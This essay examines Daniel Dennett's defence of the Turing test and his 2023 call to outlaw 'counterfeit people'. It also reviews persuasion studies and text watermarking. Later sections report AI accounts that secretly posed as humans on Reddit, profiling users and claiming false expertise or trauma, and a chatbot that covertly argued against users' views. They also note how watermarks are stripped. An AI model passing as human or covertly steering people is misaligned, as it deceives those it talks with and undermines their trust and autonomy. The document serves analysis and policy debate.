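# Daniel Dennett on the Turing test and "counterfeit people"

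## Turing's imitation game and Dennett's view of minds

The Turing test, or imitation game, is a test in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a human and must say which is the human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to avoid the question of whether machines can think. In 1985 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) defended it as a demanding standard for machine thought. In 2023 he called for severe criminal and civil penalties for making AI that passes as human, and he traced the fashion for such AI to Turing's proposal. Whether these two positions are consistent depends partly on what the game measures and partly on what Dennett thought a mind was.

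### The game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes a game with only human players. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another, who knows them only as X and Y, questions them to determine which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he may answer that it is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman won't help, because the man can say the same. All answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter that prints at the far end of a wire), so that the players' voices don't reveal who they are.

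A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the simpler version in general use, in which an interrogator must say which of two players is a person and which is a machine. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator get it right.

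The judge knows that one of the two is a machine and is trying to identify it. This makes the judge much harder to fool than people who suspect nothing, and quite unintelligent programs have fooled such people for long stretches. The rules also require the machine to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. The question "Are you a machine?" would expose it at once, however intelligent it was.

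Turing wanted the game because he thought the original question hopeless. Settling it by how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think" would mean relying on an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. The game gave him a closely related question in clearer words. It also separated intellectual from physical abilities, so that a machine would not be marked down for doing badly in a beauty competition. The judge can ask about almost anything else. In Turing's specimen exchange, the judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying he could never write poetry), then for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, then for a move in a chess position. The witness takes about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Such a mistake helps a machine pass as a man, since, as Turing remarked, slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a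 man pretending to be a machine.

*Turing's Brainchild*, an essay on the proposal, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop. The net lets everybody see whether the ball went through, which people would sometimes disagree about if they had to judge by eye without it. Similarly, a reader who doubts that Turing's substitute captures thinking can still tell whether something has passed.

Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet lose the game because what it does is very unlike what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does turn out to play well. Success is therefore a reason to credit a machine with thought, but failure proves little, since an intelligent thing may be bad at passing for human or may not want to.

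### A forecast, not a pass mark

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The Manchester computer of his day held about 165,000 digits. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so a program at the 70 per cent level would still lose most of its games. Turing also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

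The five minutes and the 70 per cent are part of Turing's prediction, but many people have taken them as the definition of passing. When Turing introduced the game he set no time limit or percentage; his standard was how often the interrogator goes wrong when a man and a woman play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the time, the percentage and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. Confusing the prediction with the definition led to claims in 2014 that a program named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had fooled 33 per cent of the judges at one competition. The trial was very small, and even a large one with the same result would have confirmed the prediction without settling whether the test was hard.

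A five-minute Turing test is a restricted test, meaning one that limits the topic, the time or the judge's freedom to probe. In 1985, Dennett defended the unrestricted test, in which the judge may raise any subject and probe as hard as they like.

### Three ways to predict a chess move

Dennett taught at Tufts University for half a century. The university's *Remembering Daniel C. Dennett* credits him with 21 books and more than 560 articles, mainly on the philosophy of mind, science and biology. Unusually for a philosopher, he also had practical experience of Turing tests. He chaired the committee of the Loebner Prize, an annual competition of restricted Turing tests. By his own account in the foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), he did so in the prize's second, third and fourth years, but according to the university's notice it was the first three.

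Dennett's view of minds starts from a question about prediction. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person playing chess against a computer might work out the computer's next move. The chess problem in Turing's specimen exchange can serve as an example. The judge has only a king, on its home square. The machine has a king two squares in front of the judge's king and a rook in a corner on the machine's own side of the board. It is the machine's turn, and it has nineteen legal moves.

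One could predict the machine's move from physics, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. This would mean recording the state of every component, applying the laws of nature, and tracing the electrical energy through the machine until it prints a reply. He thought this would work in principle but that nobody should attempt it. One could instead take the design stance, which would mean obtaining the program and following its instructions by hand, assuming that every part works as designed. Most people predict what an alarm clock will do this way, without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon.

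Taking the intentional stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, without considering its wiring or program. The predictor assumes that the machine wants checkmate and knows the rules and where the pieces stand, then works out what a rational player would do. Only one of the nineteen moves, the rook to the far end of the board, gives mate at once, so the predictor expects that move. This takes a few seconds and works for any competent chess program on any hardware.

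Dennett estimated that in a typical chess position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so the intentional stance shortens the list without always identifying the move the program will make. It also fails if the program plays badly or someone has unplugged the computer, and one then has to predict from the machine's design or physics. But by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for their own designers to predict by following the code. Dennett wrote that a player could refuse on principle to treat the machine as an agent and "accept its checkmates".

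### Belief without a hidden ingredient

In 1971 Dennett presented the intentional stance more or less as advice on how to play against computers. He was not asserting that the machine really had beliefs, and anyone who disliked the word could speak of "belief-analogues" and make the same predictions. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim that a system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one.

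The obvious objection to Dennett's view is that it would attribute beliefs and desires to everything. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. If we say the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict its behavior perfectly. But everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. With people, animals and chess computers, attributing them is often the only way to predict what they will do.

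A more serious worry is that belief now seems to depend on the observer, since a cleverer one might not need the intentional stance. Dennett answered with a story about Martians who can predict human affairs particle by particle. A woman is heard on the telephone confirming that the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and asking the caller to pick up some wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only through an immense calculation that covers every near-collision on the road, and still misses that countless other sequences of physical movements would have ended with the same car in the same drive. That regularity exists whether or not anyone notices it, so for Dennett belief is objective, even though it is visible only from the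 intentional stance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares beliefs on this account to the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, yet it can still be true that a country lies on the equator.

All this can sound like behaviorism, which had a large following in the psychology and philosophy of the mid-twentieth century. One branch held that a statement about somebody's mind is really a statement about what that person would do in various circumstances. Gilbert Ryle, who supervised Dennett's doctorate at Oxford, was among its leading figures. The standard difficulty is that the translation from mental terms to behavior can never be completed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the example of a dental appointment. Turning up at two o'clock shows that a patient believes the appointment is at two only if the patient also wants to keep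 it, and "wants" is another mental word. Dennett ascribed beliefs and desires together, on the assumption that the agent is rational, and judged them by how well they predicted behavior, rather than attempting the translation. He freely admitted that each is defined through the other, and wrote in 1971 that the circularity was no accident.

Dennett disagreed with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behavior by an organism's history of rewards and gave little weight to inner processes. Dennett objected that such an account, even if true, would tell us very little about how the internal machinery produces the behavior. He used a thermostat to show why the machinery matters. An ordinary thermostat can be credited with about half a dozen "beliefs", but nothing in the device makes them beliefs about heat, because the same mechanism with other attachments could control the water level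 in a tank. He then imagined a thermostat with an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably cold on learning that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition requires far more complicated machinery, and the resulting device could no longer control a water tank. At some point, though no single "magic moment" marks the change, it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

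A test that looks only at behavior thus demands a lot of the system producing that behavior. Dennett thought the demands were very heavy because of combinatorial explosion. Adding ten per cent more inputs, or ten per cent more words to recognize, tends to make a system more complex by orders of magnitude, and designers soon run out of computing capacity. The brain is finite, compact and fast, so it must have some economical and extensible way of representing the world. Dennett expected some version of the hypothesis that brains work in a language-like code to prove correct. He denied only that such a code is what makes something a believer. In his view, an inner state counts as a representation because of its role in guiding behavior.

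This is a minority position. Most philosophers of mind think that believing something, in the central cases, means having an inner representation of it that plays the right role, and they find it odd to say that a good enough chess program has beliefs about its queen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of views like Dennett's with the case of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even before anyone has looked inside his head. Dennett's opponents can accept this and add that behavior is only evidence of belief. The dispute matters less for the Turing test than one might expect, since on either view a long and varied conversation is good evidence of belief. The two sides disagree about a system that behaves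 perfectly but has the wrong internal workings. If no such system could be built in practice, the disagreement has little bearing on the test, and combinatorial explosion is the start of an argument that none could.

Dennett also distinguished attributing beliefs to a program from calling it a person. In 1971 he observed that people treat chess computers as agents with aims and information without first deciding whether the machines are conscious or what standing they have among moral agents.

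### From chess programs to chatbots

Unlike chess programs and thermostats, today's chatbots can hold conversations. They are built on large language models, which are programs that engineers train on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, a fragment at a time. Developers then train the models further so that the continuation reads as a reply. In the Tufts Now interview *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, Dennett called large language models mostly unanticipated, "certainly by me".

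His main statements on the test and on humanlike AI span 38 years:

- 1985: in the essay "Can Machines Think?", he defended the unrestricted test as a demanding standard for machine thought.
- 1997: in a postscript to that essay, he looked back on the Loebner Prize competitions.
- 2019: in an essay on the future of AI, he argued for making intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues.
- 2023: in *The Atlantic*, he warned against "counterfeit people", his term for AI products that can pass as real human beings in digital settings.

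## Why Dennett thought the Turing test was hard to pass

Turing proposed his test to end an argument about definitions. In *Can Machines Think?*, Dennett (1985) complained that it had prolonged the argument instead. He thought Turing had designed "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper", a test severe enough to satisfy any skeptic. Philosophers had read it as a definition of thinking and tried to imagine machines that would meet it without thinking. Dennett believed that most of them had badly misjudged how hard the test is, and he wrote the essay to help them imagine it properly.

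### A test for great cities

In Dennett's main illustration, someone tired of arguing about which cities are great proposes a test. A city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua* (pike dumplings in crayfish sauce) for lunch. These things don't make a city great, and Dennett admitted that he didn't care about some of them at all. But a visitor can check them in a day, and a city that has them all almost certainly has much else that would take years to check.

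Great Falls, Montana, could rig the test for a great city. Its chamber of commerce could hire some musicians, a few basketball players and a quenelle chef, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. The town would then pass without being any greater than before. If the test were a definition of greatness, the mere possibility of this case would refute it. But it is still good evidence of greatness, because no town is likely to go to the trouble. Dennett thought that Turing's critics kept inventing cases like Great Falls and mistaking them for refutations of the Turing test.

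Dennett's comparison is weaker than he allowed, because towns have no reason to cheat on his city test, whereas everyone who enters a machine in a Turing test is trying to pass it. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this objection with the example of Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* but had none of an intelligent being's other skills. Dennett therefore needed to show that rigging the Turing test would be too hard. It is harder to rig than the city test, which has only four items, all published in advance. A judge in the unrestricted Turing test can ask anything he or she can think of, and the machine's builders don't see the questions beforehand.

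### The quick-probe assumption

Dennett called the premise that nothing could win the unrestricted Turing test without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things the "quick-probe assumption". On this assumption, success in a short conversation predicts success at other intelligent tasks. A winner might not appreciate ballet or understand quantum physics, but Dennett thought everyone would still recognize it as a thinking thing.

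His argument can be set out in steps:

1. In the unrestricted test the judge may ask about anything, and the machine's builders cannot know the questions beforehand.
2. Even short, ordinary questions take wide knowledge of the world to answer, and the ability to apply that knowledge to cases nobody has described before.
3. No machine that anyone could build can hold a ready-made reply to everything a judge might type.
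4. A machine that keeps winning must therefore work out its replies from what it knows, and the same ability would let it do indefinitely many other intelligent things.
5. Something that can do indefinitely many intelligent things thinks, by the standard that people apply to one another.
6. So a machine that wins the unrestricted game thinks.

In his foreword to Epstein's collection, Dennett suggested that Turing may have borrowed the test from René Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that conversation would always distinguish a man from a machine. Descartes reasoned that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for every situation, and that no machine could in practice have enough of them. Dennett agreed about the difficulty but concluded that a machine that could converse would have to work in some better way.

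Dennett used an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd to show how much knowledge an ordinary question demands. In the sentence "A committee denied a group a parade permit because they advocated violence," any adult reader will take "they" to mean the group. If "advocated" is changed to "feared", "they" means the committee, although the grammar is the same. The reader needs no expertise to see this, but does have to know that committees issue permits and groups apply for them, that officials dislike riots, and that officials might refuse a group for advocating violence but would be unlikely to give their own advocacy of it as a reason. A judge can easily think of such questions on any subject, and can then ask what the group is likely to do next.

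Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* later proposed a test made entirely of such pairs as a more practical alternative to the Turing test. The two sentences in each pair differ by a word or two, which changes what an ambiguous word refers to. Language models have since learned to solve most of these puzzles, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on any single question. Dennett's argument depends on the judge being free to move on to something else, which a fixed set of puzzles doesn't allow, however clever they are.

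Many people will resist the claim that anything able to do indefinitely many intelligent things must think, because they suspect that thinking requires consciousness. In a postscript, Dennett answered that a computer could be programmed to be self-conscious, which he took to mean roughly that it could distinguish itself from the rest of the world. Mealing (2024), in *On Turing, his famous 'Test' and its implication*, quotes his reply to people who look at a computer's chips and cannot believe that it could be conscious, which is that the gray matter inside a skull looks no more promising. Mealing objects that we know about consciousness only by having it, and grant it to other people because they behave as we do when we are conscious. But this objection comes close to conceding Dennett's point, since the judge in the Turing test also relies on behavior.

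### Block's list of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test with no intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, explains how it works. The machine stores every possible one-hour typed conversation in which its side reads like the talk of a sensible person. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is over. Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He argued that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it.

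Dennett's answer was combinatorial explosion. The machine is possible in logic and impossible in any universe like ours. McDermott's figures show by how much:

- A keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space. A judge who may type 500 characters at a time has 95⁵⁰⁰ possible messages, or about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸.
- Nearly all of those are gibberish. If the judge must use the 10,000 commonest words, with a small allowance for names and punctuation, roughly 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ messages remain.
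- The machine needs only one reply to each message, so its replies do not multiply the possibilities. But the judge sends about 50 messages in an hour, and the table has to cover every sequence of them: (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰, which is 10 to the power 18,350.

McDermott prints the last exponent as 17,500, apparently a slip, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle. The judge's first message alone would therefore require more table entries than the universe could hold, even if each entry took up only one cubic Planck length.

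McDermott argues that nobody knows how to shrink Block's table very far without serious research on how to represent knowledge and follow a conversation. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The full table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, for Fred and for every other name, though the branches are otherwise alike. A programmer could store the name in a memory slot and keep a single branch, but the machine would then have started to keep track of what the judge has told it. Mealing suggests that combinatorial explosion may no longer matter, since today's computers have access to databases that already contain the combinations they need. But no database could contain them, and a language model instead computes each reply from a store that is tiny compared with Block's table.

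Other writers have gone further than Dennett needed to. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that if one accepts an overwhelming probability in place of a logical proof, the physical limits on how much information the universe can hold rule out Block's machine. McDermott questioned whether the machine would be stupid even if it existed. An automatic procedure might in principle convert a working model of a human mind into a table with the same behavior, and it isn't obvious that the conversion would destroy the mind. Most people who hear of Block's machine think it would be stupid, and they may be right. Dennett could concede this because he was not offering a definition.

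Still, the arithmetic proves less than Dennett's argument requires. It rules out a machine that stores every reply, but not one between a lookup table and a thinker, with methods good enough for conversation and little else. Dennett's claim that no such machine could be built was a prediction about engineering, though a well-supported one in 1985.

### French's complaint that the test is too human

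The cognitive scientist Robert French objected instead that the test was too hard to be of much use. French (1990) accepted that a machine which passed would be intelligent, but argued that in practice only something that had lived a human life could pass. In his version, the judge asks questions that draw on unconscious associations, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or how suitable "Flugly" is as the surname of a glamorous film star or as a child's name for a teddy bear. People agree surprisingly often on such things without being able to say why. The judge surveys people beforehand and picks out the contestant whose ratings differ from theirs, so an intelligent machine with a different body and upbringing would fail at once.

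In a later paper, *Peeking Behind the Screen*, French compared the Turing test to a test of strength in which people must lift a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who lifted it would certainly be strong, but nobody ever will, so the test can't be used to find out who is strong.

Dennett and French disagreed less than this suggests. Both thought that passing would show intelligence, and Turing had already accepted that failing would not show a lack of it. French adds that the questions that make the test hard may not be the ones that test intelligence. The parade permit question requires a general understanding of people and institutions, whereas the "flugly" question requires having grown up among English speakers. A judge who relies on questions of the second kind will reject many things that can think, and the test then provides no evidence about their intelligence.

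Dennett had taken up a related worry in the first postscript to his essay. He had often argued that real understanding requires senses, an ability to act on the world and a history of doing so, and he had called programs that only exchange words "bedridden", so he needed to explain why he trusted a test conducted entirely by typing. He replied that if eyes, ears, hands and a history are necessary for thinking, nothing without them will pass. He considered this an empirical claim that someone might one day test. French was making much the same prediction. Both could be wrong if a program picked up the traces that human lives leave in writing.

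### ELIZA, PARRY and CYRUS

Some programs had appeared to do well in conversation long before 1985, and Dennett used them to show what happens when the judge can't probe freely. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) played a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. People expect roughly this of a therapist, so the program needed no knowledge. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, as Mealing recalls from Weizenbaum's book.

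PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who tried to tell its interviews from those of real patients did no better than chance. Dennett was unimpressed, because the psychiatrists had asked only questions a doctor could properly ask a patient, and a paranoid patient's evasions can hide many of a program's failures. Weizenbaum had mocked the experiment in a 1974 letter to a computing journal by claiming to have simulated infantile autism with an ordinary electric typewriter, which did not respond when someone typed in a question.

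CYRUS was a more serious piece of work, and Dennett treated it with more respect. Janet Kolodner wrote it at Yale as a model of memory. It took in news reports about Cyrus Vance, then the American secretary of state, and answered questions as if it were Vance. When asked whether his wife had ever met the Israeli prime minister's wife, it answered that she had, at a state dinner. This was not in any report. The program inferred it by identifying the kind of occasion to which both men would have brought their wives, then searching for one. Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, to test whether the program could identify Indira Gandhi and Margaret Thatcher as women, but CYRUS could not answer yes or no.

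When the real Vance resigned in 1980, the program could not understand the news. It understood fewer than two dozen kinds of event, such as flights, press conferences and state dinners, and resigning was not one of them. Dennett remarked that it might have done better with a report that a witch had turned Vance into a frog.

Dennett therefore concluded that it is very hard to judge what the whole of such a program can do from a sample of its performance, and very hard not to judge too generously. In a passage reprinted in Ray Kurzweil's 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he described all large AI programs as "Potemkin villages", facades like those of a film set. Programmers have limited time and money, so they build the parts that somebody is likely to look at. A hostile judge who is free to ask anything can test for the parts they left out.

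The essay therefore ends with a warning. Firschein (1986), summarizing it for an AI mailing list, reported its conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions of it are everywhere. Dennett meant that people constantly judge intelligence from a little conversation. This mostly works when they judge one another, but they were starting to judge programs that gave advice in medicine and other sensitive fields the same way, and he feared that overestimating such a program could do enormous harm. He called this a social as well as a philosophical problem. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) still cited ELIZA as proof of how readily people credit machines with understanding.

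### The Loebner Prize

Dennett soon saw restricted tests up close. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test and a much smaller annual prize for the most humanlike entry. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on November 8, 1991, when Dennett already headed the prize committee. Ten judges recruited through a newspaper advertisement conversed with six programs and four people. The committee knew that the programs had no chance in an open conversation, so it limited each contestant to a single topic. Even so, the winning program, whose topic was whimsical conversation, convinced five of the ten judges that it was human. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer, one of them because they thought no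 human would know so much about Shakespeare.

Later contests were little better. According to McDermott, conversations usually lasted five minutes, and the organizers asked the judges not to probe too sharply. Contestants learned to invent zany characters, keep the judges talking about themselves, and use up the time with long prepared speeches. These tactics failed when a judge tried to expose the program. Quite unsubtle questions exposed every program entered in the 1990s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

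Dennett and Danny Bobrow, another member of the AI community, proposed changing the rules to add a preliminary round, like the compulsory figures that ice skaters once had to perform. Programs would have to work out what pronouns refer to, as in the parade-permit sentence, and deal with arguments that leave a premise unstated. Only those that did well would go on to entertain the public. Loebner refused and Dennett resigned. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) quotes him explaining that serious laboratories stayed away because winning took "too much Disney and not enough science". He told the magazine that a team with a real language-understanding system would not enter a contest that a hobbyist could win with tricks. He compared it to entering a Ferrari in a race to the bottom of a mountain when the first car over the cliff wins.

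Loebner (2003) wrote that he had offered the prize on condition that a contest took place every year, and denied interfering in anything else. In an email two years earlier, Loebner (2001) recalled that the committee had "resigned en masse". Salon's reporter suspected snobbery and thought the new round was meant to get rid of the amateurs. Dennett more or less admitted that it would have got rid of most of them. But his complaint follows directly from the essay, because a contest whose rules stop the judges from testing the programs hard measures showmanship.

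His opinion of the unrestricted test did not change. In a lecture at Maastricht in October 1997, five months after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Dennett (1997) looked for a "sword-in-the-stone" test, a feat that would settle whether a machine can think, as drawing the sword settled who was king. He thought that chess could no longer serve as this test, that the restricted Turing test was problematic, and that no machine would pass the unrestricted one in the foreseeable future. How well that forecast has held up is disputed, and Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people disagree over whether large language models have passed at all.

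Dennett defended the test again in *Turing's Brainchild*, his introduction to Turing's paper for a Santa Fe Institute collection. He wrote that Turing's proposal, which readers often call behavioristic, is "better seen as just scientific", because whatever thinking is, it ought to have observable effects. The institute published the collection in 2024, the year Dennett died, but the latest dated work in the introduction's bibliography is from 2019. He may well have written the piece before chatbots built on language models became widespread, so it is doubtful evidence of what he thought of the test after encountering them.

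## What a counterfeit person is, and the ban Dennett wanted

In 1985 Dennett feared that people would trust programs too much after a little conversation. By 2023 programs could hold a conversation, and he thought companies were building them to be mistaken for humans. *The Atlantic* published his warning, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, on May 16, 2023. He called counterfeit people, the AI products that pass as human, "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

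### What counts as a counterfeit

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes a clear case of counterfeit people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that they were AI. The system guessed users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts and tailored its replies accordingly. Some comments claimed professional authority or personal trauma.

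An openly labelled chatbot is not a counterfeit person, however fluent it is, because it misleads nobody about what it is. The Zurich accounts were not deepfakes, because they did not imitate the face or voice of a particular person. A human fraudster with an invented identity is just as deceptive, but he can keep up only so many conversations at once, and the police can arrest him.

Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel had trained a chatbot on Dennett's writings and put the same ten philosophical questions to it and to him. Experts on his work picked out his answers more often than chance, but they sometimes mistook the chatbot's answers for his. In *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about law and technology, suggests that this project may have contributed to Dennett's unease.

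The same language model can be used for a chatbot labelled as AI or for a counterfeit person with an invented Reddit profile. This makes a ban on "making" counterfeit people harder to draft than a ban on making false banknotes, which have few honest uses.

### The argument

The *Atlantic* essay is short and makes many claims quickly. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Counterfeit money undermines the trust on which society depends, and societies have punished it severely for that reason.
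2. AI that passes as human undermines trust between people in the same way.
3. People find it almost impossible not to treat a fluent talker as a person, which is to say, not to take the intentional stance toward it.
4. Whoever controls the counterfeits can therefore steer what citizens notice and believe, until they either accept their own subjugation or stop paying attention.
5. The counterfeits can multiply and evolve without anyone directing them.
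6. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, so the law should treat making counterfeit people as a very serious crime.

The historical claim about money is only partly right. Building on a comment from a reader, Tim Worstall, Danaher notes that some false coins contained cheap metal and did damage trust. Others were false only because someone other than the sovereign had struck them. Rulers punished those forgers for threatening their power, and often debased the coinage themselves to pay for wars.

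The best point in the analogy between counterfeit money and counterfeit people is that a few fakes can make everyone doubt the real thing. Dennett asked readers how they would like it if their friends and family tested them with trick questions whenever they talked online. The analogy is weaker for the person deceived, because a shopkeeper who accepts a fake note always loses its value, while someone who discusses gardening with an undisclosed AI may lose nothing.

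People readily treat fluent programs as persons, as they did with ELIZA in the 1960s. Dennett's claim that they can hardly help it is an exaggeration, since suspicious judges exposed the Loebner programs with ordinary questions. The claim holds better for people who have no reason to be suspicious, which is most people most of the time.

The claims about steering citizens and about evolution are forecasts. In his Tufts Now interview, Dennett said programs might evolve without any plan because people will pass on the ones that hold their attention and drop the boring ones, so the best manipulators will spread. Something like this already happens when companies keep the version of a product that users return to most. But people still decide which models to train and release.

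The premise about democracy is a claim in political philosophy. Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist, and Danaher credits Schliesser with the reply that democracy requires only consent, whether or not it is well informed. Voters have always been badly informed about many things. Dennett could lose nothing important from his argument by using a weaker premise, that consent counts for little when the people who benefit from it obtained it by deception.

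### The remedies

Dennett wanted to outlaw both the creation and the "passing along" of counterfeit people. The second offense follows currency law, which makes it a crime to knowingly spend a counterfeit note even if someone else printed it. Someone who knowingly circulated AI output stripped of its identifying marks would be guilty, as would whoever removed the marks.

Dennett wanted those marks to be watermarks modeled on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings printed on many banknotes. Software in scanners and photocopiers recognizes such patterns and blocks copying. He proposed that AI output carry a similar pattern and that manufacturers of phones, computers and televisions install software to detect it and interrupt with a warning, so users would not have to examine every message themselves.

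He also wanted strict liability for AI companies, so a victim would not have to prove negligence or bad intent. A company would be liable for any misuse of its products, and of the products of its products. Dennett expected this to make the companies and their insurers very keen on clear labelling. He opposed capital punishment, but thought it would be reassuring if executives and technicians risked spending the rest of their lives in prison, as well as paying billions in restitution.

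Dennett moves from strict liability to life imprisonment within a few lines of the essay. Strict liability is fairly conventional, since civil law already applies it to defective goods. But criminal law normally reserves its heaviest sentences, such as life imprisonment, for people who meant to do harm or were reckless about it.

An AI that reliably identifies itself is not a counterfeit person, so under the ban a company could still sell humanlike chatbots as long as nobody could mistake them for people. In practice, Dennett was asking for mandatory disclosure, with penalties far heavier than any disclosure law imposes.

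### Watermarks in plain text

An image or a video has room for a hidden pattern. Plain text has only its words, so a watermark has to lie in the choice of words. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, the program uses the preceding word to divide its vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part, which look random to anyone without the key, and then favors green words. A detector with the key counts them. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of *T* words by a human writer should contain about *T*/2 green ones, and the detector measures how far the actual count *g* exceeds this:

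z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose that 70 per cent of the words are green. In a 200-word text, that is 140 green words and a z of about 5.7, which would happen by chance roughly once in a hundred million texts. In a 20-word message, it is 14 green words, which would happen by chance about once in seventeen messages. Such a detector could identify an essay but would often be wrong about text messages, where a counterfeit person is likely to operate. Rewording the text also weakens the watermark, and anyone can run an openly published model on their own computer with the watermark switched off.

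A deeper difference from banknotes is that the EURion pattern is on genuine notes, so a forger has to reproduce it, whereas a watermark on AI output would be on the fakes, so a forger would only have to remove it. The remaining text would look like anything a person might type. Matching the banknote system would mean marking real people instead, for example by having them prove their identity before posting, and they would lose their anonymity. Dennett admitted that his system would not be foolproof. It might keep counterfeits down to a nuisance in video, but probably not in short text.

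### Testing the claim about manipulation

The best evidence that AI can steer people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

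The AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, some of them world champions. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

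The AI's advantage had little to do with seeming human, so this result supports Dennett less than it appears to. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, participants rated it as more humanlike, but its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The AI had been more persuasive because it made more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Its influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

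Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The covert chatbot hid its aim, but participants presumably knew it was a chatbot.

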